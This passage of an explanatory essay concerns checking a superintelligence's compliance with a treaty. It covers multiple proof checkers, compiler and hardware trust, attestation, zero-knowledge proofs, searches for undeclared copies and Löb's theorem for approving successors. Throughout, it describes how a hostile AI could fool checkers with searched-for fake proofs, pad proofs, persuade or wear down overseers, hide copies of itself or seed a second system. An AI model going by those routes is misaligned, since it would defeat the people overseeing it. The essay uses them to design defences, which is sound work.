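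But those agents were mostly trying to prove true theorems, so they could succeed with valid proofs. A system whose program breaks the agreement has no valid proof to offer, so exploiting a bug in the checker is one of the few ways it could get the program to run.

The spike may also be a hopeful sign. A kernel is a small program with a narrow job, so a determined search could find most of its bugs, which nobody expects for an operating system. The parties could have rival AIs search for months before the first treaty proof arrives. But the prover needs only one usable bug that the defenders missed.

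### Two checkers that each fail once in a hundred cases

The usual argument for a second checker relies on multiplying the two checkers' failure rates. Suppose one fake proof in a hundred gets past checker A, and one in a hundred gets past checker B. Real checkers should do far better, but these figures keep the arithmetic simple.

```
chance of fooling both = chance of fooling A
                         × chance of fooling B, given that A was fooled
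```

Suppose checkers A and B each accept 1 in 100 fake proofs. If their failures are independent, a fake that passes A is no more likely than any other to pass B, so the chance of a fake passing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But if B's author copied some code from A, so that half the fakes that pass A also pass B, the chance is 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher.

Even without copying each other, two teams that implement the same elaborate rule may well make the same mistake, because some rules are easy to get wrong. Paulson compares the reported cause of the Lean bug with several soundness bugs in Rocq that came from the kernel's support for recursive functions and pattern matching.

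Even the figure of 1 in 10,000 applies only to a fake picked at random. A prover with its own copies of the checkers can test fakes in private and submit only one that passes. By the time the receiver sees the file, the chance that it will fool both checkers is 100%. With independent checkers that each accept one fake in a hundred, and one attempt per second, the search takes:

| Checkers | Average number of attempts | Time on one machine |
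|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 10,000 | Under 3 hours |
| 3 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 4 | 100 million | 3 years |

Each extra checker makes the search a hundred times longer, but a data centre with 1,000 such machines could still get past four checkers in just over a day.

A capable prover could list the flaws in each checker and look for two that fit together, instead of guessing at random. In the Collatz proof, the two were a place that one checker never inspects and an expression that the other wrongly accepts. With five flaws in one checker and four in the other, there are only 20 pairs to try.

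No amount of intelligence or computing power will let a prover fool the checkers unless a fake proof exists that all of them accept. If one exists, a more capable prover may find it, however rare it is. The checkers can all have flaws as long as no single proof can get past all of them. This is why an updated nanoda was enough to stop Kumar's proof while Lean's kernel still had its bug.

A fake proof is less likely to fool every checker if the checkers are written by different people, in different programming languages and with different methods, because they should have fewer flaws that the same proof could exploit. Translating the proof into another logic and checking it there as well would help more, since the second checker would not have to implement the same awkward rules.

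A proof that a checker is sound, like the one for con-leche, is better still, because it covers every fake proof anyone could write. A prover would have to attack the theorem's assumptions instead.

A receiver could also keep one checker secret. The prover couldn't test fakes against it, so the original one-in-a-hundred chance would apply again, which would matter most if a single failed forgery ended the agreement. The other parties would object to a checker they can't inspect, since its owner could use it to block any proof. A superintelligence might also guess which mistakes human programmers are likely to make. A secret checker is therefore useful only alongside the public ones, and the parties would need to limit what its owner can do with a rejection.

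### The machines needed for checking

All this assumes that the receiver has the hardware to run the checkers. Buzzard needed his borrowed 96-core machine to *compile* Anthropic's Fermat proof, which means running the instructions in its source files to produce the formal proof. The receiver can skip that step if the prover delivers the finished proof as an exported file. Sutherland published such a file for the 17-million-line Riemann proof. It is 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche can check it in under four minutes with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. A well-equipped university department could run that check.

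Larger libraries are coming. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the details of a Lean project that confirms the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 100 million. The project has 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines. Building it on a British supercomputer took more than 240,000 processor hours, or about 27 years on a single processor.

De Moura already considered 50 million lines too many for the current way of running outside kernels, and in October he reported proposals for libraries of over a billion. If file size and memory grew in proportion from the Riemann proof, a billion lines would need a file of about 3.6 terabytes and 3 terabytes of memory. Lean's developers want a more compact file format and a way for outside checkers to work through a project in stages.

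The size of a proof also limits which parties to a treaty can check it. If only two governments own a large enough machine, every other party has to take their word for the result. A hostile prover could pad its proof to keep the others from checking it, or make it so slow to check that people are tempted to skip the slower proof checkers. The parties should agree in advance on a maximum file size and running time, and refuse any proof that exceeds them. The superintelligence would then have to find a shorter proof.

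A limit on proof length is less harsh than it sounds, because a long proof can sometimes be made much shorter. Five days after the Riemann proof came out, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Any limit will still exclude some safe programs.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

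The Riemann proof is the most thorough test so far of whether people can check something they can't read. Alpöge released 175,187 files on 20 November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains no comments and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. According to Torres, they are whether the Lean statement means what the theorem says in ordinary words, whether the files compile, whether the finished proof is of that exact statement, and whether it exploits a kernel bug. Because these tests were public before the proof was, nobody could accuse the checkers of choosing convenient ones.

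Sutherland's log shows how far the checks had got by 22:05, Greenwich time, on the first day:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile every file | No errors |
| Official kernel, going through the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted, after 28 minutes |
| con-leche, latest version, on the exported proof | Accepted, after 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, going through the compiled files | Accepted all, but five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
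| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | Declined to judge, because they didn't support one data type in the proof |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |

The Lean community blog reports that dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same export file. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo, which also finished without errors on 21 November. That day, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their full confidence in the proof.

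Some of the code skips the checks that Lean's ordinary software performs, so only the kernels could have caught a faulty step. The fake Collatz proof had skipped those checks too, four months earlier. Skipping them is a legitimate way to write a proof, but it made the independent kernels much more important than in a typical project.

The announcement came before every check had finished. On the morning of 22 November, according to Maier, neither the official kernel's run on the exported file nor the full comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for had produced a verdict. Mathematicians could reasonably announce the result because they could withdraw it later, but a party deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence should wait for the last check. The shorter version of the proof made waiting easier, since Rubinstein's comparator run, which used six kernels, accepted it after five hours.

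The Riemann check worked on a proof that no human could have refereed in the ordinary way, but Claude was involved at nearly every stage. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. There is no sign that this caused a problem, and nanoda and the official kernel give some independence. In a treaty, though, a prover from the same family of models could help produce the proof, the checker and the report of the result. The parties should start the checks themselves and read the verdicts directly from the checkers' output, which takes only a few typed commands.

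### A procedure for the parties

For a treaty with a superintelligence, the Riemann procedure needs a few changes:

1. Fix the statement before asking for the proof. The parties put the theorem in a file of its own, with the proof left blank, and each keeps a copy. Software then compares this file with what the system claims to have proved, as volunteers did with the Riemann hypothesis.

2. Accept only an exported proof. Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, so compiling a hostile proof means running hostile code. An exported proof is data for a checker to read.

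3. Isolate the checker. It should run on a machine with no network connection, which its owners erase afterwards, and it should produce nothing but a verdict and a log. A maliciously written file might still exploit a fault in how the checker handles memory. Lean now supplies a version of its kernel that stops when it detects such a fault, instead of continuing and perhaps giving a wrong answer.

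4. List the axioms. Lean can print every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on, and the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. For the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Ilunga described, the list showed a fourth, which amounted to trusting the compiler. The parties should agree on the permitted axioms beforehand and refuse a proof that uses any other.

5. Run several current checkers. They should come from different authors, and at least one should have a proof of its own soundness. Each party runs them on its own machines and confirms that it has the same file as the others. The parties also keep the file, so that they can check it again whenever somebody fixes a bug in one of the checkers.

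6. Agree in advance on what happens if the checkers disagree.

The Collatz case shows the danger of using an old checker, but an update can introduce a new bug, and a superintelligence might arrange for somebody to propose such an update. People need to review each update, and they could run the previous version alongside the new one for a while. They could also wait some weeks after receiving a proof before acting on it. Gopinathan reported the Lean bug three days after Kumar's proof appeared, and a hidden flaw in the proof of a less famous theorem would probably take longer to find.

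The rule for disagreements between checkers is the hardest to get right. If a majority decides, a prover facing six checkers has to fool only four. If all six must accept, it has to fool every one, but more good proofs will be rejected. Suppose each checker independently rejects one good proof in a hundred. All six will accept a good proof with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%, so about 6% of good proofs will be rejected. That rate is tolerable in a treaty because the system can try again with a differently written proof, whereas letting in one bad program may be irreversible.

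A checker may neither accept nor reject a proof. On the first day of the Riemann check, con-leche and con-ron declined because the supplied versions were too old, and lean4lean stopped at its step limit on five files. Sutherland sensibly used a newer con-leche and raised the limit, but a hostile prover could exploit this willingness to adjust the checks. It could write a proof that the strictest checker declines, hoping that people will drop that checker or switch to a newer version with a bug the prover knows about. The parties should therefore decide beforehand which limits they may raise, how far, and which versions they may use instead, and they should not run the program if a checker still gives no verdict.

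If one checker rejects the proof, people should find the step where it disagrees with the others, which they can do without understanding the whole proof. Gopinathan turned the Collatz fake into an example small enough to examine, and engineers could do the same with a disputed step. If the rejecting checker is at fault, its developers fix it, and all the checkers recheck the proof from the beginning.

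Nobody has to read the proof in this procedure, which is a safeguard because a superintelligence might be able to write an argument that convinces people of something false. Even a proof written in good faith can leave expert readers unsure for a long time. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

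The people using a proof checker can be charmed or worn down, even though the checker can't. A system could send a clear, friendly explanation with its proof, but Bastounis and colleagues warn that a successful Lean check does not show that an accompanying written argument is correct. The system could also argue that a rejection was obviously a software fault, or that people would die if checking took another day. If the parties have settled the limits and the rule for disagreements in advance, they can refuse to hear such arguments during a check and accept only the proof file from the system.

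## Making sure the proved program is the one that runs

Even if every checker accepts the proof that a program stays under its byte cap, the data centre could be running a different program. To rule that out, the parties have to follow the program from source code to machine code, from a file on a disk to the code in memory, and from there to the behaviour of the chip.

### From source code to machine code

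Programmers usually write source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. A proof about the source code therefore relies on the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how badly this can go wrong. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes a trick he played in three steps:

1. He altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that let him in as any user.
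2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this. So he made a second alteration: whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both alterations back in.
3. He compiled the altered source code once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted the alterations from the source code.

After that, the source code of both programs was clean, but every new compiler still contained the trick. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. A compiler like his could delete the test that keeps a program under its byte cap. Attackers have since tampered with programming tools, including Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015, according to wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016).

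One defence is a *reproducible build*. Several people compile the same source code on their own machines and check that the results are identical, bit for bit. This exposes a machine that somebody has tampered with, but it doesn't help if everyone uses the same compromised compiler.

*Diverse double-compiling* uses a second, unrelated compiler, B, to check a suspect compiler, A, which was supposedly built by compiling its own source code with itself. People first compile A's source code with B. The resulting compiler should behave like an untampered A, although its machine code will be different. They then use the resulting compiler to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with, the output should match A exactly. Thompson's compiler would fail this test unless B contained the same trick.

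Engineers can also prove that a compiler is correct, as they have for the C compiler CompCert. According to the website of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time. In its central part, they found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tried, but they did find bugs in parts that the proof didn't cover.

For a treaty, the best option is probably to prove the theorem about the machine code rather than the source code, as Appel's group did. The parties then don't have to trust the compiler. The developers of seL4 get the same benefit by using an automatic tool to prove that the compiler's output matches the C code they verified.

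### From the file to the running program

Next, the parties have to confirm that the machine has loaded the right file. They can use a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. With a good hash function, changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint.

In a *secure start-up*, code built into the chip calculates the hash of the first program and refuses to start it unless the hash is on an approved list. That program checks the next one in the same way, and so on. The chip can also keep a running record of everything it loads:

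```
record := hash(record, hash of the next program)
```

Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, a program that loads later can't erase the evidence of what came before it. *Attestation* lets somebody outside see this record:

1. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and its record with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it.
3. The inspector checks the signature, and compares the record with the one the proved program should produce.

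The random number prevents a machine from replaying an old answer, but a machine running a different program could still forward the question to one running the proved program and pass back its reply. Inspectors therefore also need to know which key belongs to which physical chip.

Attestation covers what the machine loaded, but an attacker might alter the program afterwards. The proof can rule this out if the theorem includes the ban on unapproved code changes and the hardware works as its description requires.

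The processor in the chip that keeps the record could also have flaws, and engineers have begun to verify such processors. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* reports that lowRISC has published a formal proof for Ibex, the main processor in an open-source security chip called OpenTitan. The proof covers runs of any length, whereas more common methods check only a limited number of steps.

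Hashes and signatures, like the certificates for an agent's actions, are only as secure as the cryptography behind them. The parties could rely on them less by comparing the contents of a read-only memory with the proved program byte by byte, then loading the program from that memory.

### Fetzer's argument that nobody can prove anything about a machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verifying programs is impossible in principle. As Barwise explains in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is part of a physical system, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it, which always leaves some uncertainty. Because no guarantee of a program's performance is possible, Fetzer concluded, trying to provide one has little to offer and could do a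 lot of harm.

He was arguing against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that people could in principle work out, from a program's text alone, every consequence of running it. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter that Barwise's article had left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's sentence. Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the real machine or a mathematical description of it.

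Barwise accepts that a theorem is about a model, and that nobody can prove that the model fits the world. But this is true of all applied mathematics, which engineers use successfully anyway. He thinks models of computers are better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, the AI pioneer John McCarthy lists ways a verified program could still fail, such as the machine breaking or its manual describing it wrongly. He adds that engineers can also verify that a hardware design matches its manual, which moves the uncertainty to a lower level of the machine.

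Paulson (2025) answers in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument works only against somebody who claims that a proof makes testing unnecessary. Testing alone can miss failures that occur only under unusual conditions. After driving a car for an hour, you can predict fairly well how it will handle a hill, but Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof can rule out such surprises in the program, so people can concentrate their tests on what the proof assumes.

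This is a good answer for ordinary engineering, where nothing is trying to make the hardware misbehave. Differences between the model and the real machine are more dangerous when a hostile program can search for ones to exploit. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. Such a program does nothing that a normal description of the processor forbids. A superintelligence may find many more such effects, so the parties can't assume that the remaining errors will occur at random.

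### What the seL4 proofs cover

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best evidence of how much a proof can narrow the search for faults. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program can use. The verified part of seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers have proved that the C code does exactly what the specification requires. For some types of processor, they have also proved that the machine code matches the C code, and that the kernel does not let one application change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission.

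seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted:

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The hand-written machine-level code is correct | There are about 340 lines of it for ARM processors |
| The start-up code is correct | The proof begins after about 1,200 lines have already run |
| The kernel handles the processor's caches correctly | The model leaves them out |
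| The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it | A fault can change anything |
| Other devices don't overwrite the memory | Some can write to it without going through the processor |
| The model includes every way for information to leak | The developers know that it doesn't |

The developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code violated its specification. In that time, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware. The developers still run hundreds of tests after each change, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they wanted.

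Two of the assumptions would cause problems in an AI data centre. Graphics processors normally read and write the computer's main memory directly, so the parties would have to verify the software that controls the processors or use hardware that limits which memory they can access.

The other problem is timing. Suppose one program knows a secret bit and another is allowed to contact the outside world. The first program can send a 1 by filling the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, or a 0 by doing nothing. The second program then times its own reads, and a slow read means 1. No message has passed between them, and seL4's proof about secrets remains valid because the model doesn't include these delays. Researchers have built a defence called time protection, and Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on one step towards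 verifying it, which is to prove that the C code touches only memory addresses in its own partition.

A proof also can't prevent a cosmic ray from flipping a bit in memory. A common safeguard is to run the same program on two processors and stop if their results differ.

### The quarrel over VIPER

The designers of the VIPER processor used that safeguard and also tried to prove their design correct. Britain's Ministry of Defence developed VIPER in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Its promotional material advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

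Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who did the main proofs, objected to this claim in public. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, argues that nobody can prove anything about a chip, only about a description of one. The designers had described VIPER at four levels, from what each instruction does down to the individual logic gates. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reviewed the evidence for NASA:

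| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The second level matches the top level | Cohn's machine-checked proof, which took six months |
| The third level matches the top level | An unfinished proof |
| The gates match the third level | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns, which nobody had shown to cover every case |

The finished proof covered less than it seemed to. Both of its levels used the same undefined symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof didn't show that VIPER could add correctly. The top level also left out some of the chip's safety features, such as stopping when the memory fails to respond.

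The descriptions contained mistakes that the chips didn't share. In one, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. The manufacturers had worked from other documents and had started making chips before Cohn's work began. The chips could therefore also contain errors that didn't appear in the descriptions.

Brock and Hunt found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design. In a foreword to their report, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device. Randell (1990), in *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip*, passed on a press report that VIPER's first commercial customer, an Australian maker of railway signals, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. A lawsuit over VIPER was withdrawn by June 1991, according to a message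 cited in MacKenzie (2006), *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, described the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof".

The parties to a treaty could avoid this quarrel by following Cohn's advice that anyone who calls a system "verified" should state which descriptions the proof connects, what it assumes and which features it leaves out. If the treaty requires only "a verified program", they risk the same dispute with much more at stake.

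### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that graphics processors run a program only after checking its proof. People would then no longer have to verify afterwards which program the machine had loaded, but the chip itself would become the obvious target for attack.

An attacker with physical access might open the chip and disable the check. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest surrounding the chip with sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation, movement, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the chip would erase its secret keys or destroy itself. They acknowledge that an attacker could then easily put the hardware out of action by triggering the sensors. They would also like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. That proof would need a model of everything an attacker could do to the device, which is far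 harder than describing a processor.

The factory is another weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which somebody adds a tiny hidden component to a chip. A rarely used instruction gradually charges the component, which opens a back door once fully charged. A proof about the original design would not reveal the component, because it isn't in that design. They call for protected factories, a reliable record of where each chip has been since it was made, and designs that people can inspect for additions. Kershaw's answer for VIPER was to pay for a second gate-level design in a different technology. The parties could do something similar by running the program on chips from two rival suppliers and stopping it if the results differ.

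AI chips are still far from this. Nvidia's data-centre processors have supported attestation since the H100 generation, but their reports cover the chips' built-in software and settings. Evidence about the AI program has to come from the computer's main processor. Neither processor requires a proof that the program is safe.

Recent attacks also show how much attestation depends on physical security. The TEE.fail attack, described in October 2025, used a device built for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. With it, researchers extracted secret attestation keys from Intel processors. Somebody with such a key can sign a false report about what a machine is running, and the researchers showed that this also undermined the protection of work on Nvidia's chips. Intel says its technology isn't meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable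 to a customer who trusts the cloud company's staff, but under the data-centre agreement, whoever controls the building may be the party that the inspectors suspect.

### Checking a program without seeing it

So far, the inspectors have needed a copy of the program. Its owner may refuse, since a rival could run the copy or look for weaknesses in it. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing why. Here the claim would be:

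```
public:   the treaty term, the proof checker and a fingerprint c
secret:   a program P, a random number r and a formal proof
claim:    hash(P, r) = c, and the checker accepts the proof
          that P meets the term
```

Map colouring shows how this is possible. Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The prover swaps the colours at random and covers every country. The inspector picks a border, and the prover uncovers the countries on either side. If their colours differ, the prover covers them, swaps the colours at random again, and lets the inspector pick another border. The inspector never learns the colouring, because the colours change every time.

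If the prover is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the lie, so the chance that it survives 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000. Mathematicians know how to turn a claim like this one into an enormous map that has a valid colouring only if the claim is true. Practical systems use faster methods based on arithmetic, like the certificates for single actions.

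In 2024, Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built zkPi, a system of this kind for Lean. Given four and a half minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in Mathlib. A proof that fills gigabytes would be far beyond its capacity.

For neural networks, researchers have mostly worked on proving a different claim, that a hidden model produced a certain output. In 2024 the zkLLM paper reported that its system needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours per pass on similar equipment. Newer systems are faster, but they prove the same kind of claim. Such a proof shows that the owner hasn't swapped the model for another, but not how the model would respond to other inputs.

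A less demanding option is to keep the evidence secret until someone has a reason to examine it. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), the user of an AI's answer first has independent checkers test a formal proof that the answer follows published rules. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the answer, the proof and the checker's version in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and the commitment prevents them from substituting a different one. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this method lets the auditor see the proof being checked.

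A zero-knowledge proof about a hidden program does not show that the machine is running that program. The chip would have to attest that the program it is running has the same fingerprint, c, which raises all the same problems with keys and tampering.

### Searching for undeclared copies

All these methods apply only to declared machines. If the system has secretly sent a copy of itself to another country, every proof about the original remains valid, and every declared chip can still correctly attest that it is running the right program. The claim that no other copy exists covers every computer and disk in the world, so people have to go and look for copies.

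A stored copy is almost impossible to find. The system in the earlier example takes up a trillion bytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Running a copy takes processors, electricity and cooling, so inspectors would do better to search for those. They could compare chip factories' sales records with the chips they find, look for unexplained power use and interview staff.

Counting chips works well against large diversions. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered AI chips, and inspectors ask to see 300 of them, chosen at random. If 1,000 are missing, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only eight are missing, enough for one powerful server, the chance is about 2%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to ask for about 31,000 chips. Monitoring electricity use wouldn't help much either, since a server with eight chips draws roughly as much power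 as a few household heaters.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in, but customers could choose whether to install it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest processors that work only in permitted places, or only while they receive a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator. A hidden copy couldn't run on such a chip for long. It could still run on older chips without these limits, or on chips from an undeclared factory, so inspectors would also have to track chip-making equipment and processors already sold.

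## Updates, successors and conditional promises

A proof that a program stays under its byte cap applies only to that program. If the system changes its code, the proof remains valid for the old code, which the machine no longer runs. A superintelligence that improves itself may change its code often, so the agreement needs a rule for updates.

### No new version without a new proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose the simplest rule, which is to "never run versions that don't provably obey" the requirements. They compare this to medicine, where a company must satisfy a regulator before selling a new drug, except that here the hardware would enforce the rule. Each new version comes with a proof that it meets the same specification, and the same outside checker tests the proof. The old version keeps running until the checker accepts the new one.

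Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an update. It installs an update only if a proof shows that the update is safe until it is itself replaced, and a text comparison shows that the update mechanism, including its proof checker, is either unchanged or removed. Engineers then have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that whatever its logic proves is true. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe too, because each must pass the same two checks before it is installed.

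The handover between versions needs care. Suppose the old version has sent 900,000 of its million bytes. A new version whose counter starts at zero can correctly prove that it will never send more than a million, and the two together could send 1.9 million. The theorem for the new version has to include what the old one sent:

```
for every run t of the new version and every step i:
    sent_by_old_version + sent(t[i]) ≤ 1,000,000
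```

A system that learns changes the numbers in its neural network too often to supply a new proof each time. The parties can instead ask for a proof that the software around the network enforces the term whatever those numbers are. Then only changes to that software need a new proof.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies a similar rule to an AI agent system that gains new abilities with each release. The developers carried a core of safety invariants through six further releases and asked whether the original invariants still held without modification. One release added an ability without requiring any new invariant. The machine check of the core used a model of the system, and the running software may differ from that model.

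The rule doesn't cover a separate system built elsewhere. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent could make itself easy to inspect after secretly changing something in its surroundings. For example, a system could send out the design for a second system without exceeding its byte cap, then submit flawless proofs for all its own updates. The parties would have to look for the second system the same way they would look for undeclared copies.

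The rule also depends on the specification staying the same, but the parties will sometimes want to amend it. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts would control such changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working system with a similar structure. It is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and users can change its rules while it runs. Each change needs a Lean proof that programs which already worked will still give the same results. One accepted change gave `(2 3 4)` a meaning, so that it now multiplies the numbers to give 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The system rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists. Users can also change the test that proposed changes must pass, but that change must itself pass a test one level up.

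A treaty could have similar levels. The checker would test programs against the specification, a vote would change the specification, and a larger majority would change the voting rules. The top level has to be a rule that nobody can change, or that people change through ordinary politics. A proof can show that a program never accepts an amendment without the required signatures, but not that the system didn't manipulate the people who signed.

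### Löb's theorem

The problem is harder if the system itself has to approve its successors, for instance because it builds them faster than people can follow. It then has to rely on proofs that a successor will find later, and Löb's theorem, published in 1955, limits how far it can do so.

Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic, and let □A mean "T proves A". Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if A has a proof in T, then A is true", then T also proves A itself:

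```
if  T ⊢ (□A → A),  then  T ⊢ A
```

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself about a statement unless it already knows the answer. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □A → A.
2. Add the axiom "A is false" to T. The enlarged theory proves that A has no proof in T.
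3. If A has no proof in T, then adding "A is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. "A is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves A.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this matters for a system that builds its own successors. Suppose that both the system and its successor reason in T, and that the successor takes an action only after proving that the action keeps the agreed term. Before handing over, the old system wants to prove that everything the successor does will keep the term. The natural argument is:

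1. If the successor takes action a, then T proves that a is safe.
2. If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. So if the successor takes action a, then a is safe.

The successor's code establishes step 1, but the old system can't prove step 2 for every action. For example, T proves that sending two million bytes is unsafe. If T also proved step 2 for this action, T could prove that it contains no proof that the action is safe. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The old system therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the successor is safe.

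Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own logic. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can't act on the report until it has obtained the proof and checked it line by line, even though it can already predict the result. This is merely tedious when the proof is finished, but the machine can't check a successor's future proofs because they don't exist yet.

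The old system can get round the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. Then:

```
a system using T₃ can approve a successor using T₂
a system using T₂ can approve a successor using T₁
a system using T₁ can approve a successor using T₀
```

A system that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a line of a hundred successors, but each can prove less than the one before. Limiting the proofs to safety properties doesn't help. The old system then has to prove only that the successor's logic is consistent, but it can't prove even that about its own logic.

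### Attempts at repair

Weaver first considers changing the machine's instructions so that it may act on "A has a proof" whenever it may act on A. This solves the problem of the assistant but leaves others unsolved. For example, let A(n) mean "the nth possible proof does not prove that 0 = 1". T proves that each A(n) has a proof, but it can't prove "A(n) for every n", because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

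Weaver therefore adds a new concept to the logic, calling a statement *assertible* if a perfect justification for it exists. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but not the reverse. The new logic proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and Weaver shows that it never proves a false statement of arithmetic if the original theory was sound. A machine that may act on assertible statements could approve a successor that uses the same logic. But the logic deliberately omits the step from "assertible" to "true", so the people who write the machine's instructions have to take that step themselves.

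Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Kumar worked on a different repair in the proof assistant HOL4. They used a copy of higher-order logic, "inner HOL", defined as a mathematical object inside the ordinary logic, "outer HOL". Outer HOL can show that if inner HOL proves a statement, the statement is true, but only by assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Proofs in inner HOL can't use that assumption. They can use a weaker one if outer HOL assumes more, but trusting proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals requires assuming n + 1, so the assumptions still have to get weaker at each step.

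Their way off the ladder is to count updates. Let `Safe(t, v)` mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let `L(t)` say, roughly, that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Every version uses the same rule:

```
install v only with a proof that:
    for every t, if L(t) then Safe(t, v)
```

Proving that the first version is safe for t + 1 updates requires proving that anything it installs is safe for t updates. Outer HOL assumes L(t + 1), which is enough to trust a proof from L(t) that the new version is safe for t updates. The new version needs one cardinal fewer, since it has one fewer update to cover. Because t can be any number, the rule never has to change, and later versions can replace the update mechanism itself.

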